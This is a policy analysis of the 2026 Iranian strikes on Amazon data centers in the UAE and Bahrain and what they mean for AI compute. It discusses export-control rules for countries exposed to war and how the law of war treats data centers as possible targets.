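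*Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on December 5 that the United States and Iran were still trading strikes, though less often than in the war's first months, as they fought for control of the Strait of Hormuz. Qatari and Emirati officials had met Vice President JD Vance two days earlier to try to revive talks. But *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar et al., 2026) reported that same week that Trump had ruled out any further agreement with Iran.

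### Amazon's account and Iran's

Amazon has said little beyond its status posts, and Iran has reasons to exaggerate.

| Attack | Amazon's account | Iran's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, March 1 | Drones directly struck two facilities | The attacks were meant to reveal the sites' military role | Long outages at many AWS customers |
| Bahrain, March 2 | A drone hit close to one facility | It targeted the facility deliberately | One group of data centers lost power |
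| Bahrain, July 21 | No comment | Cruise missiles destroyed the site | Satellite images of extensive damage |

The July attack is the least certain. TechSpot found no independent confirmation the next day, and the outage isn't evidence of an attack because Bahrain had already been offline for months. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) later reported the attack as fact and cited satellite images. The images show severe damage to the site, but the earlier strikes could have caused some of it. CNN also dates the first attack on the site to April 30, apparently confusing it with the date of AWS's status post.

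Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers between them by early August, according to CNN. One was Iranian, and the United States struck it in response to Iran's attacks.

### Why copies in nearby buildings failed

AWS divides its cloud into regions, such as Bahrain, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. AWS puts a region's zones far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. It also keeps them within about 100 kilometers of each other, so that a signal can make the round trip between two zones in about a millisecond. A bank can then record each payment in two zones at once without its customers noticing a delay.

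This design works well when zones fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a region has three zones and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose the danger is war. Each year there is a 2% chance of one, and in a war the enemy has an even chance of hitting each zone. Each zone still has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. But the enemy hits at least two of the three in half of all such wars, so the chance of losing at least two is:

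2% × 50% = 1%

The risk of losing two buildings together is more than thirty times higher, even though the risk to each one is the same as before. An enemy that wants to shut down a cloud region will also target several zones, which further raises the risk of losing two together.

In the UAE, the March strikes seriously impaired two of AWS's three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on the other two. Customers could soon save and retrieve new files, but many older files were unavailable until AWS repaired the damaged buildings. By September, AWS listed all three zones as affected. It had stopped trying to recover data held only in mec1-az2, one of the zones, but was still trying to recover the rest.

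Customers of AWS's Bahrain region lost any data they had not copied elsewhere. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, the damage covered several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Copies in Frankfurt or Mumbai would have survived, but they cost more because cloud companies charge for moving data between regions, and many customers had thought a second zone in the same region was enough.

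### Lost services and how customers moved

The strikes interrupted basic cloud services that other companies build on, including rented servers, file storage, databases and the web page customers use to control them. Banking, payments and ride-hailing apps failed across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal. The National (2026) reported that government bodies also relied on the damaged services.

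From the first days, AWS told customers to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe," according to a post quoted by 404 Media. Some moved quickly. The software company Kong had restored part of its service from a backup region by the evening of March 2, although its customers could not yet change any settings, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). On March 26, Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access* (2026) advised users of its security software to move from Bahrain to Europe or India.

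Most AWS customers in Bahrain left in the few weeks between the first and second losses there, according to an AWS statement republished in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* In *Impaired Cluster Operations*, MongoDB told users whose databases were still running in Bahrain that they could neither move them nor back them up, and that they had no way to recover data held only there.

Some banks and public bodies can't move their data abroad because their countries require them to keep it at home. RUSI argues that the strikes weaken the case for such laws, because the laws can block backup abroad, the only form of backup that worked. It adds that most governments don't know which of their essential services depend on which cloud data centers.

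### Explanations for the targeting

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centers, because Iranian drones are accurate enough to hit buildings of that size. Two direct hits on one company's facilities are also unlikely to have been accidental. The March strike in Bahrain is harder to judge because the drone missed the building.

Iran says it struck the data centers because of military use of the cloud. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the Iranian news agency Fars as saying that Iran hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting its enemies. In July the IRGC called Amazon a cloud provider for American military intelligence. There is good evidence that the US military uses AWS in general. Amazon is one of four companies in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud program, and Kahn reports that the military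 runs Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work.

The evidence about these particular buildings is weak. CSIS writes that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data, but cites no source for it. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew of any military work at the sites, since cloud companies do not publish where customers' programs run and can shift them from region to region. Nobody has shown that the strikes disrupted an American operation. (Whether possible military use makes a data center a lawful target is a separate question.)

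Economic pressure fits Iran's behavior better. Iran has also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist sites, which imposes costs on Gulf states and their trading partners. RUSI points out that hitting an American technology company could also hurt the US stock market, and that every drone uses up some of the defenders' interceptors. Millions of people could notice the outages. The economic motive is still an inference from the pattern of attacks, because Iran's statements about the data centers emphasize their military links.

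A third explanation is that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues confidently that Iran designed the attacks to make companies hesitate. The best evidence is the threat to Stargate. The campus was unfinished in April, so bombing it would have done more to frighten investors than to weaken the US military. But the IRGC tied that threat to American attacks on Iranian power plants, so its immediate purpose was to deter Washington. Iran may well have wanted both effects, but there is no public record of its deliberations to confirm this.

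### What the strikes show about AI campuses

AWS has not published a list of the equipment it lost. It reported failures in the ordinary services that run websites and business software. Some of the servers AWS rents out contain AI chips, so the strikes may have destroyed some of these chips, but no public evidence suggests that the data centers held many. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, before the rush to build AI data centers. CNN's headline about "AI data centers" therefore goes further than the evidence.

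Some of what happened would still apply to an AI campus, which, like an ordinary cloud site, depends on cooling units, generators and other outdoor equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. An AI campus needs far more cooling and power than an ordinary cloud site and is easy to find by satellite. But it has many buildings, so a drone that wrecks one hall may leave the others running, unless they share a damaged substation or cooling plant.

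The main loss in Bahrain, customers' data, would be the easiest for an AI company to avoid. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. The company could keep a copy in another country at almost no cost and save training checkpoints there.

AI chips would be much harder to replace. AWS's customers could move because other regions had enough ordinary servers for them. At 35,000 Blackwell chips per 100 megawatts, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would hold about 350,000. No company is likely to keep that many idle elsewhere, and a new order would have to wait behind other buyers. The strikes on AWS give little evidence of how long replacement would take, because nobody has yet tried to replace a large AI cluster after an attack.

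### Companies, insurers and Gulf governments

Amazon says it will stay in the UAE and Bahrain. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised news on restoring service there "in the coming months". It will report again on Bahrain in early 2027. It has not given a reopening date for either country.

Customers' programs have moved out of the Gulf more visibly than construction projects. Brookfield Asset Management, a Canadian investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. In October, G42 was still on its prewar schedule for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Soliman found in May that American cloud companies had mostly kept quiet about their plans and that some were waiting to see how the war went. Industry sources told him that projects could resume quickly once the outlook was clearer.

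Difficulty getting insurance may delay some data center projects. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering their projects and that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks. A company that can't insure a data center has to bear any loss itself or persuade a government to share it.

In September the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), an American bunker builder put the cost above $2,000 per square foot, twice that of a normal building. A shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. That is about the price of 5,300 AI chips at $300,000 per eight-chip server, so a company filling the shelter with such chips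 might accept the cost. Time is a bigger obstacle, since the builder expected an underground site to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary one. Heat is also harder to remove from below ground.

Air defense is the other main proposal. Soliman writes that Gulf states could either put dedicated missiles, guns and perhaps lasers around each large cluster, or add data centers to the sites that their national systems protect, alongside power plants and hospitals. He wrote in May that it was not yet clear which combination they would choose. Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement with Pakistan and Turkey in August and another with Qatar around the start of December. Both agreements concern national defense, and the governments have not presented either as a plan for protecting compute.

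Soliman thinks defending data centers is "eminently feasible". According to figures he cites, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and about 7% of the missiles and 5% of the drones reached the ground and did damage. Those are good results for a country as a whole, but 403 weapons still got through. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, the formula for finding a missing chip in an audit can also be used to calculate the risk to a data center. Fourteen drones would have about an even chance of scoring at least one hit, and 59 would have a 95% chance. Iran launched an average of more than 70 drones a day over the period. The formula assumes that the drones' chances are independent and that defenders treat the data center like any other target. Dedicated defenses could lower the 5%, while a large simultaneous attack could raise it by using up interceptors.

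### Whether the war has damaged the Gulf's prospects

CSIS argues that the attacks ended investors' assumption that the Gulf was an unusually stable place to build. It says company boards now have to justify ten-year investments within range of missiles and drones, and foreign engineers have a reason to work elsewhere. CSIS also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14%, Saudi Arabia's by about 3% and the UAE's by about 5%. It reports that Gulf officials have begun to ask whether their alliance with Washington protected them or made them a target.

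Soliman thinks the advantages that drew AI companies to the Gulf have survived. State funds there can invest tens of billions of dollars and wait decades for a return, and energy is cheap. The region is also close to large markets, so a signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. He adds that Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in early May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

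The financial argument is the strongest of these, and CSIS partly accepts it, expecting Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington but not to redirect their technology investment. Soliman acknowledges that the energy argument depends on Iran not destroying Gulf power plants. The geographic argument is weaker than it looks, because models can be trained far from their users, and a chatbot often takes longer to compose an answer than the signal takes to cross an ocean. The fast connections also rely on undersea cables through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, so fighting there could cut off a campus even if no drone hit it.

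Taiwan is also an imperfect comparison, because China has threatened the island's chip factories for decades without bombing them. Soliman said the Gulf's recovery would depend on how soon the war ended. He wrote that in May, before the June deal collapsed and Amazon gave up on its customers' data in Bahrain.

The two readings differ most over private companies, which have to answer to shareholders and insurers. State-backed construction has continued, so the war has not stopped the Gulf's AI plans, but it has probably made them more expensive and more dependent on government money. The number of AI chips that American companies install in the UAE will be better evidence of their confidence than their announcements so far.

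## How export rules treat other places exposed to war

If export rules account for the danger of war, it should be harder to send AI chips to a country under threat than to a similar country at peace. The Gulf alone can't show whether it is, because American bases and Emirati money complicate every decision there. Better test cases elsewhere include countries that BIS reclassified soon after fighting and countries planning large data centers within reach of a hostile neighbor.

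### Arms embargoes and Group D:5

Group D:5 includes several war zones, but being at war does not determine membership. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) listed Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria among its just over twenty members, and BIS presumes denial of AI chips for all of these. Zimbabwe is also on the list although it is not at war, and Ukraine and Israel are not on it.

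The State Department imposes an arms embargo to keep weapons from a government or an armed group, either to punish it or to stop a conflict from getting worse. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that the department then has a policy of refusing any defense trade with the country. The embargo also affects AI chips through Group D:5.

Suppose a Sudanese company wants 1,000 H100s for a data center in Khartoum, where civil war broke out in April 2023. BIS would presume denial of the license application. It would do the same if the data center were in Frankfurt, because the headquarters test covers companies based in Sudan. The chips would be away from the war in Frankfurt, so the embargo is meant to keep them from the company, and any protection for the chips is a side effect.

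Cambodia's recent history suggests the same thing. The United States imposed an arms embargo on it in December 2021, citing Chinese military influence, corruption and human rights abuses. Cambodia fought Thailand along their border for five days in July 2025. The White House announced the end of the embargo on October 26, the day the two countries signed a truce in front of President Trump. Fighting broke out again in December, and in February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Cambodia from D:5 to match the State Department's decision.

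Exporters still need a license to send AI chips to Cambodia because it remains in D:1, but they no longer face the presumption of denial that comes with D:5. They have also needed a license for Thailand since November 2026 because of the risk of diversion. The two countries, which had recently shelled each other, ended up in similar positions for reasons unrelated to the fighting.

### Occupied and unoccupied Ukraine

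The Bureau of Industry and Security's country table leaves Ukraine out of Group D and puts it in several parts of Group A because it belongs to international export control regimes. Going by these lists, a Ukrainian company with no Chinese parent or customers can import H100s into Kyiv without a license, even though Russia has fired thousands of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities since February 2022.

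Export rules treat occupied territory very differently. Section 746.6 of the EAR requires a license to send almost anything except food, medicine and some communications software to Crimea and to the areas of Donetsk and Luhansk that Russian-backed authorities claimed as republics. BIS allows only a short list of license exceptions for Crimea, which it defines to include the land and any sea area that Russia claims on the basis of its annexation.

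Officials can apply export controls to only part of a country, as they have in Ukraine. An exporter has to know which part of Ukraine a shipment is going to, because a sale that needs no license in one region can need one in another, where BIS will almost certainly refuse it.

BIS didn't draw this boundary according to danger. It extended the embargo to the Donetsk and Luhansk areas in February 2022, after Russia recognized them as independent states three days before the full-scale invasion. BIS did not extend it that year to the parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia that Russian troops captured, so the control does not follow the front line either. Kharkiv, about 30 kilometers from the Russian border, has the same status under the EAR as Lviv in the far west, so the rules don't help a company choose between the two cities for a data center.

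### Armenia's licenses

Armenia is the clearest case of BIS approving a large AI project in a country that recently lost a war. Exporting AI chips there requires a license because Armenia is in Country Group D:1, along with most other former Soviet republics. Azerbaijan, the neighbor that defeated it, is also in D:1, so both countries start with the same license requirement.

The project belongs to Firebird, a cloud company based in San Francisco. Nvidia announced in June 2025 that it would work with Firebird and the Armenian government on a $500 million data center. DW reported at the time that the partners had not yet named a location, and they later chose Hrazdan, a town about 45 kilometers from Yerevan.

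Firebird (2025) announced its first US license, covering that $500 million phase, on November 20, 2025. In February 2026 it received a license for 41,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to bne IntelliNews' *US firm Firebird to expand AI supercomputing hub in Armenia* (2026). Measured by TPP, they equal about 156,000 H100s, roughly three times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. They outnumber the 35,000 Blackwell chips that Commerce had approved for G42 three months earlier, although Armenia has about three million people. Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* put the planned total at 50,000 processors in 2026, which implies about 9,000 in the first phase.

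Construction has been slower than the licenses would allow. The site opened in August 2026 with 15 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. At 35,000 Blackwell chips per 100 megawatts, that is enough power for about 5,000 chips, a tenth of the number planned for the year.

Telecompaper's *Firebird launches CIS region's largest AI factory in Armenia* reports that Firebird's next target is 300 megawatts and more than 70,000 processors by the end of 2027. Some of these will come from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. The license for GB300s does not cover Rubin processors, so Firebird will need BIS's permission again unless it already has an unannounced license.

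The license conditions are less clear than the quantities. After the first approval, Firebird's chief executive, Razmig Hovaghimian, said the company had worked out the export standards and would keep to them in other markets, OC Media reported. ServerNews writes that Firebird has reserved 20% of the compute for local users and that the rest will go to foreign companies, including the American company Perplexity. Reuters reported the same percentage for G42's share of the chips in the UAE, though BIS may not have required that split in Armenia.

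Firebird needed Washington's approval even though it is an American company, because the exemption that American companies have in Malaysia and Thailand does not extend to D:1 countries such as Armenia. The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* argues with good reason that the site exists because Washington approved it.

### The risk of another war with Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan beat Armenia in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, largely through its use of drones. In September 2022 it attacked towns and military positions inside Armenia itself. A year later it took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

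Hrazdan is about 60 kilometers from the Azerbaijani border, well within range of the drones and missiles that Azerbaijan used in 2020. The data center could also lose power without being hit, because most of Armenia's gas comes from Russia through Georgia.

American officials have presented the project as good for business and diplomacy. In remarks quoted by Armenpress, Vice President JD Vance spoke of new markets and jobs, and of "chips that simply do not exist in most countries in the world". A speech at an announcement is poor evidence of how officials reached their decision. US law keeps license applications confidential, so officials could have assessed the risk of renewed fighting without making the assessment public.

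Under the regional stability test, officials had to consider how the chips would affect the military balance. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator (2025) suggested that the project might help Armenia regain strategic parity with Azerbaijan. That seems unlikely for a data center that will mostly serve foreign companies, but if BIS had agreed, it would have had a reason to refuse the license. The test does not cover the danger that Azerbaijan might pose to the chips.

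Officials may still have considered the danger of war in another way. On August 8, 2025, the foreign ministers of Armenia and Azerbaijan initialed a peace agreement at the White House, and the United States and Armenia signed a memorandum on cooperation in AI and semiconductors. The first license followed three months later. Officials could have concluded that the agreement made Armenia safe enough for the chips, or used the chips to reward Armenia for making peace. The memorandum is better evidence for the second explanation, but both could be true.

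American ownership might also protect the site, because Azerbaijan wants good relations with Washington and would have much to lose by destroying an American company's property. That protection would depend on the relationship lasting as long as the data center. In Bahrain, by contrast, Iran attacked Amazon's data center partly because it was American.

NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* describes Firebird's plan for about 2 gigawatts of compute across Armenia, Kazakhstan and other markets. Like Armenia, Kazakhstan is in Country Group D:1, so BIS will influence how much of this compute each of the two countries gets.

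### South Korea, Taiwan and Israel

South Korea expects far more chips than Armenia and needs no license for them because it is in Group A:5 and outside Group D. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that the South Korean government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would together deploy more than 260,000 Nvidia processors. If these were all GB300s, they would equal nearly a million H100s.

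Central Seoul is only about 40 kilometers from the border with North Korea, within range of its long-range artillery. SK and Amazon are building one of the largest new AI data centers in Ulsan, on the southeast coast, more than 300 kilometers from the border. Ulsan is out of range of North Korea's artillery but not its ballistic missiles. Chips are safer there than in Seoul, but BIS has no part in choosing between the two cities because exporting chips to either one doesn't require a license.

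Taiwan is in A:6. It also has an entry in Group D for chemical and biological weapons, but that entry does not trigger the license requirement for AI chips. In May 2025, Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn announced a supercomputer there with 10,000 Blackwell processors, a modest number compared with South Korea's. A Chinese attack that destroyed every data center in Taiwan would reduce the world's supply of compute far less than one that stopped TSMC from making new chips. Export licenses govern where finished chips go, so they have little influence on the risk to TSMC's factories.

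Israel is in Country Group D:4 and still depends on the exemption for countries in A:6, which BIS confirmed in the Federal Register in July 2026. Morrison Foerster says the November rule restores the earlier requirements for the three D groups, so Israel's exemption has probably survived.

Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, and one wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, a research center. The same year, the cloud company Nebius opened a data center in Israel with about 4,000 Blackwell processors. Israeli operators take their own precautions against missiles. MedOne, for example, has run underground data centers for years, although no export license required it to.

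Saudi Arabia is also in D:4 and within range of Iranian missiles, but it isn't in A:6, so its companies need licenses.

### The places compared

The license column below applies to a local company that wants H100s and has no Chinese parent or customers. The last column gives announced totals, which may differ from deliveries.

| Place | Country Group | License? | Attack or standing threat | Announced AI chips |
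|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | D:5 | Yes, presumption of denial | Civil war from April 2023 | No figure |
| Ukraine outside the embargoed regions | Parts of A; not in D | No | Russian invasion from February 2022 | No figure |
| Crimea and the embargoed parts of Donetsk and Luhansk | As Ukraine, with a separate embargo | Yes | Russian occupation | No figure |
| Armenia | D:1 | Yes | Azerbaijani attack on its territory in 2022 | 50,000 planned for 2026 |
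| South Korea | A:5 | No | North Korean artillery and missiles | More than 260,000 |
| Taiwan | A:6 | No | Chinese threat to take it by force | 10,000 in one project |
| Israel | A:6 and D:4 | No | Iranian missiles in June 2025 | About 4,000 in one project |

Whether a country in this table needs a license depends mostly on its relations with Washington, its membership in export control regimes and, for the former Soviet republics, old Cold War divisions. The requirements do not correspond to how much danger a country faces. Ukraine and Israel need no license although they have come under heavy missile attack, while Armenia needs one although it has initialed a peace agreement.

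Seven places chosen because they are dangerous can't show that war and licensing are unrelated across the world. They may well be correlated, since D:5 contains many countries at war and most of peaceful western Europe is in A:5. But Ukraine and Israel disprove the narrower claim that exposure to attack by itself brings a license requirement.

Changes within one country are better evidence of how the rules treat war, because most of the country's other characteristics stay the same. Ukraine stayed out of Group D after Russia invaded, and Israel kept its exemption after Iran's missile attacks. Cambodia left D:5 within months of fighting Thailand, and the UAE moved up to A:5 four months after Iranian drones hit its data centers. The rules became stricter for Donetsk and Luhansk, but the trigger was Russia's recognition of them as independent states.

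The lists don't include the conditions BIS attaches to individual licenses, and one of those conditions could concern war. Armenia is the most likely place to find such a condition, because it is the only place in the table with both a large AI data center and a BIS license.

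## Whether export rules could weigh the risk of attack

BIS has never published a rule that makes the danger of attack a ground for refusing an AI chip license. It could probably adopt one without a new law. The legal case is much stronger for chips that an enemy might capture than for chips it might destroy.

### The legal basis for a conflict criterion

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act. The act's statement of policy, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lists the purposes of export controls. It does not mention goods that an enemy destroys or captures after delivery, but some of the purposes are broad.

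The act lets the government restrict exports that would add significantly to "the military potential of any other country" and so harm American security. That country does not have to be the buyer. If BIS expected Chinese troops to capture a data center and use its chips, it could refuse the license for much the same reason it refuses sales to China.

Chips destroyed in an attack would not add to any country's military potential, so to refuse a license because a missile might hit the site, BIS would have to rely on the act's other general ground, that the restriction is necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". It could argue that American forces would be drawn into defending a large site within missile range, or that an ally would lose computing its government depends on. Another clause mentions the disruption of critical infrastructure, but it covers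 goods that would be used to cause the disruption.

The act also limits what BIS can do. The government must first consider the effect on the American economy, restrict exports only as far as necessary, and keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership. These limits make a condition, such as a backup site abroad, easier to justify than a ban on chips for the whole Gulf. The act also supports such conditions by allowing any other action that is necessary to carry it out and not prohibited by law. A company would have trouble challenging a condition in court, because the act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review. Congress and the chip industry would probably be bigger obstacles than the courts.

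BIS controls AI chips on regional stability grounds. Its *Regional Stability* (2007) describes such controls as a way to keep exports from destabilizing the region they go to. The military-balance test covers exports that contribute "directly or indirectly" to any country's military capabilities, according to the June 2026 text on eCFR. That wording could cover chips that China might seize in Taiwan, but it does not cover chips that a missile would destroy. BIS could argue that a valuable target makes an attack more likely and so destabilizes the region, but because the test concerns military capabilities, that argument would work only for a site that serves armed forces.

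BIS already makes some licenses depend on how the recipient will protect the goods. For a satellite launch in a country that is neither in NATO nor a major ally, the Defense Department must approve a plan to control the transfer of technology and must monitor the launch. For high-performance computers going to certain countries, the end user must sign a security safeguard plan, according to CustomsMobile. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required approved data centers to have procedures against the seizure of chips. These requirements mainly protect technology from theft and misuse, but BIS could use them as a model for asking about the risk of missile attack and for consulting the Defense Department, which knows more about missiles.

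A criterion on the risk of attack would matter only where BIS requires a license. In the UAE, it would not apply to G42, Microsoft or the other listed recipients unless BIS also changed the terms of their exemption.

### What arms-export criteria measure

For decades, governments that export weapons have assessed the danger of war. The European Union's Common Position on arms exports gives member states eight criteria for assessing each license application, and the third and fourth concern conflict. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) contains the current wording.

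Under criterion three, a government must refuse to export military equipment that would "provoke or prolong armed conflicts" within the destination country or worsen existing tensions there. Under criterion four, it must refuse if there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the equipment aggressively against another country or to take territory by force. Officials must also consider how likely war is between the recipient and another country.

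Officials use the answer to judge whether the recipient will be the aggressor, not how exposed it is to attack. A guide for licensing officials from the Council of the EU explains that criterion four is not meant to stop exports to actual or potential victims of aggression. If Germany were deciding whether to sell Estonia an air defense radar, the threat from Russia would, if anything, count in favor of the sale, because it strengthens Estonia's claim to need the radar for self-defense. For an AI data center near the Russian border, the same threat would be a reason for caution. Officials who copied criterion four into chip licensing would therefore not be assessing the danger to the chips.

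Criterion seven of the Council of the EU's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), on diversion, comes closer to covering the risk of attack. The 2008 text required officials to consider whether the recipient had the technical capability to "use" the equipment, and the 2025 amendment changed this to "use and protect". A recipient that cannot guard its equipment may lose it to a militia or an invading army, so the new wording is relevant to capture. It is less relevant to bombing, because destroyed equipment does not reach an undesirable user.

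Article 6 of the Common Position also applies the criteria to goods on the EU's dual-use list when there are serious grounds for believing that the end user will be armed forces or internal security forces. The EU's dual-use regulation requires governments to consider foreign and security policy, including the matters in the Common Position, whoever the end user is. A European official could therefore apply these criteria to exports to a commercial data center, but would still be assessing what the recipient might do with the goods. The direct effect on AI chips would also be small, since most are made in Taiwan and never pass through Europe.

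The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers conventional weapons from tanks to rifles, but not AI chips. Article 6 forbids a transfer that would violate a UN arms embargo, or one that the exporting government knows would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether they would undermine peace and security or could help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The government must then consider measures to reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an overriding risk remains. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not join.

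| Test | What officials assess | Would it cover chips an enemy destroys? | Would it cover chips an enemy captures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regional stability | Effect on a region's military balance | No | Probably |
| EU criterion three | Whether the goods would worsen a conflict inside the country | No | Possibly, in a civil war |
| EU criterion four | Whether the recipient would use the goods aggressively | No | No |
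| EU criterion seven | Whether the goods would reach undesirable users | No | Yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Whether weapons would undermine peace or aid serious violations | No | Possibly, but the treaty excludes chips |

BIS would have to write its own test for the risk that chips will be destroyed. It could still follow the order of steps in Article 7, in which officials look for ways to reduce a risk before they refuse an export.

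### When a data center becomes a lawful target

A site's customers affect its exposure, because military users can make a data center a lawful target. The definition comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object is a "military objective" if it passes both parts of a test:

- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
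- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol. But customary law binds them to the same definition, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The Pentagon's law of war manual also contains that definition, as Lawfare notes.

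The test applies to each building individually. RUSI notes that Amazon and Google have had long-term contracts with the Israeli military and the Pentagon. These may explain why Iran wanted to hit Amazon, but they do not make every Amazon data center a lawful target. An attacker needs good evidence that armed forces use the site or will use it and, under the prevailing view, must treat the site as civilian if in doubt. Iran's stated aim of finding out what role the data centers played weakens its legal case, because an attacker must establish that role before striking.

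The risk of attack also depends on the work a site does. An attacker gains little by destroying one copy of military files that exist elsewhere, but much more by destroying processors that run an army's AI systems, particularly if the army cannot quickly find others. An AI campus that helps an army choose targets could therefore be a more valuable lawful target than an ordinary cloud site. Just Security explains that having trained a military model there in the past would not be enough to make the campus a lawful target, because the attack must affect current or future operations.

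When military and civilian customers share a building, the whole building can become a military objective. The attacker must still refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments disagree about what to count as civilian harm. Suppose an army uses 5% of the servers in a building, and hospitals and banks use the rest. The United States and Israel would not count the destroyed civilian servers, because they treat an indivisible building as a single military object. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count them. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable injuries, such as harm to patients when a hospital's systems fail, but not inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance.

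Legal writers disagree about whether the Iranian strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that they were probably war crimes. Just Security concludes that they were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that too little is public to know whether they did. Just Security's position fits the evidence better, since nobody has published a record of what was running in those buildings. The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories. This could be true of a site that runs military operations, but it doesn't hold for the whole industry.

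Article 58 of the protocol requires defending governments, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to try to move civilians and civilian property away from such objectives. The UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol, and a similar duty under customary law binds the United States. The duty does not prevent anyone from building a purely civilian data center in a city, but a government could violate it by moving its army's AI systems into that data center if it had a practical alternative.

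BIS could ask applicants whether armed forces will use a site and who else will share the building, although it does not enforce the law of war. It could then require separate buildings for military work, or at least require that this work be kept away from health and banking systems. In the UAE, the July 2026 rule lets the armed forces receive AI chips without a license, so BIS has no application in which to ask these questions. Separation would reduce the harm to civilians from an attack on the military site, but it would do little against an enemy that ignores the law.

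### Moving compute, defending it or trading it for protection

According to Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis warned in the Washington Post before the war that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers. Their warning supports keeping critical compute out of missile range. Winter-Levy and two coauthors have since taken a more moderate position in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). They accept that the United States should work with Gulf states but do not want it to rely on them too heavily. They point out that Washington has just spent heavily to bring chipmaking home from one danger zone, and argue that it should not send data centers to another. They would spread compute among allies, using Canadian hydropower, Australian sunshine and the cool climate of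 northern Europe.

The Tony Blair Institute objects that data centers are vulnerable everywhere, citing an accidental fire in South Korea that took AI applications offline. That is a good reason to keep backups in every country. But an enemy can choose to hit several sites in one week, which accidental fires rarely do.

Marks and Soliman favor defending the sites. Marks argues that a data center is no more vulnerable to missiles than a refinery or a desalination plant, which Gulf states have protected for years. Soliman wants defense arrangements to give compute the same priority as energy facilities. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, published in July (Soliman 2026), rejects the claim that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

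The comparison with oil is limited because computing can't be stored. In 2019, drones and cruise missiles cut Saudi oil production by 5.7 million barrels a day in one morning, even though the kingdom had air defenses. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, recovered by drawing on reserves and spare capacity. For AI, spare capacity has to be working chips somewhere else. Marks accepts much of this. He wants Gulf governments to sign contracts that let critical systems move to allied countries within minutes, and Soliman wants to avoid putting gigawatts of compute in a single cluster. The two camps therefore agree on dispersal more than their headlines suggest, and they disagree mainly about how much compute should stay in the Gulf.

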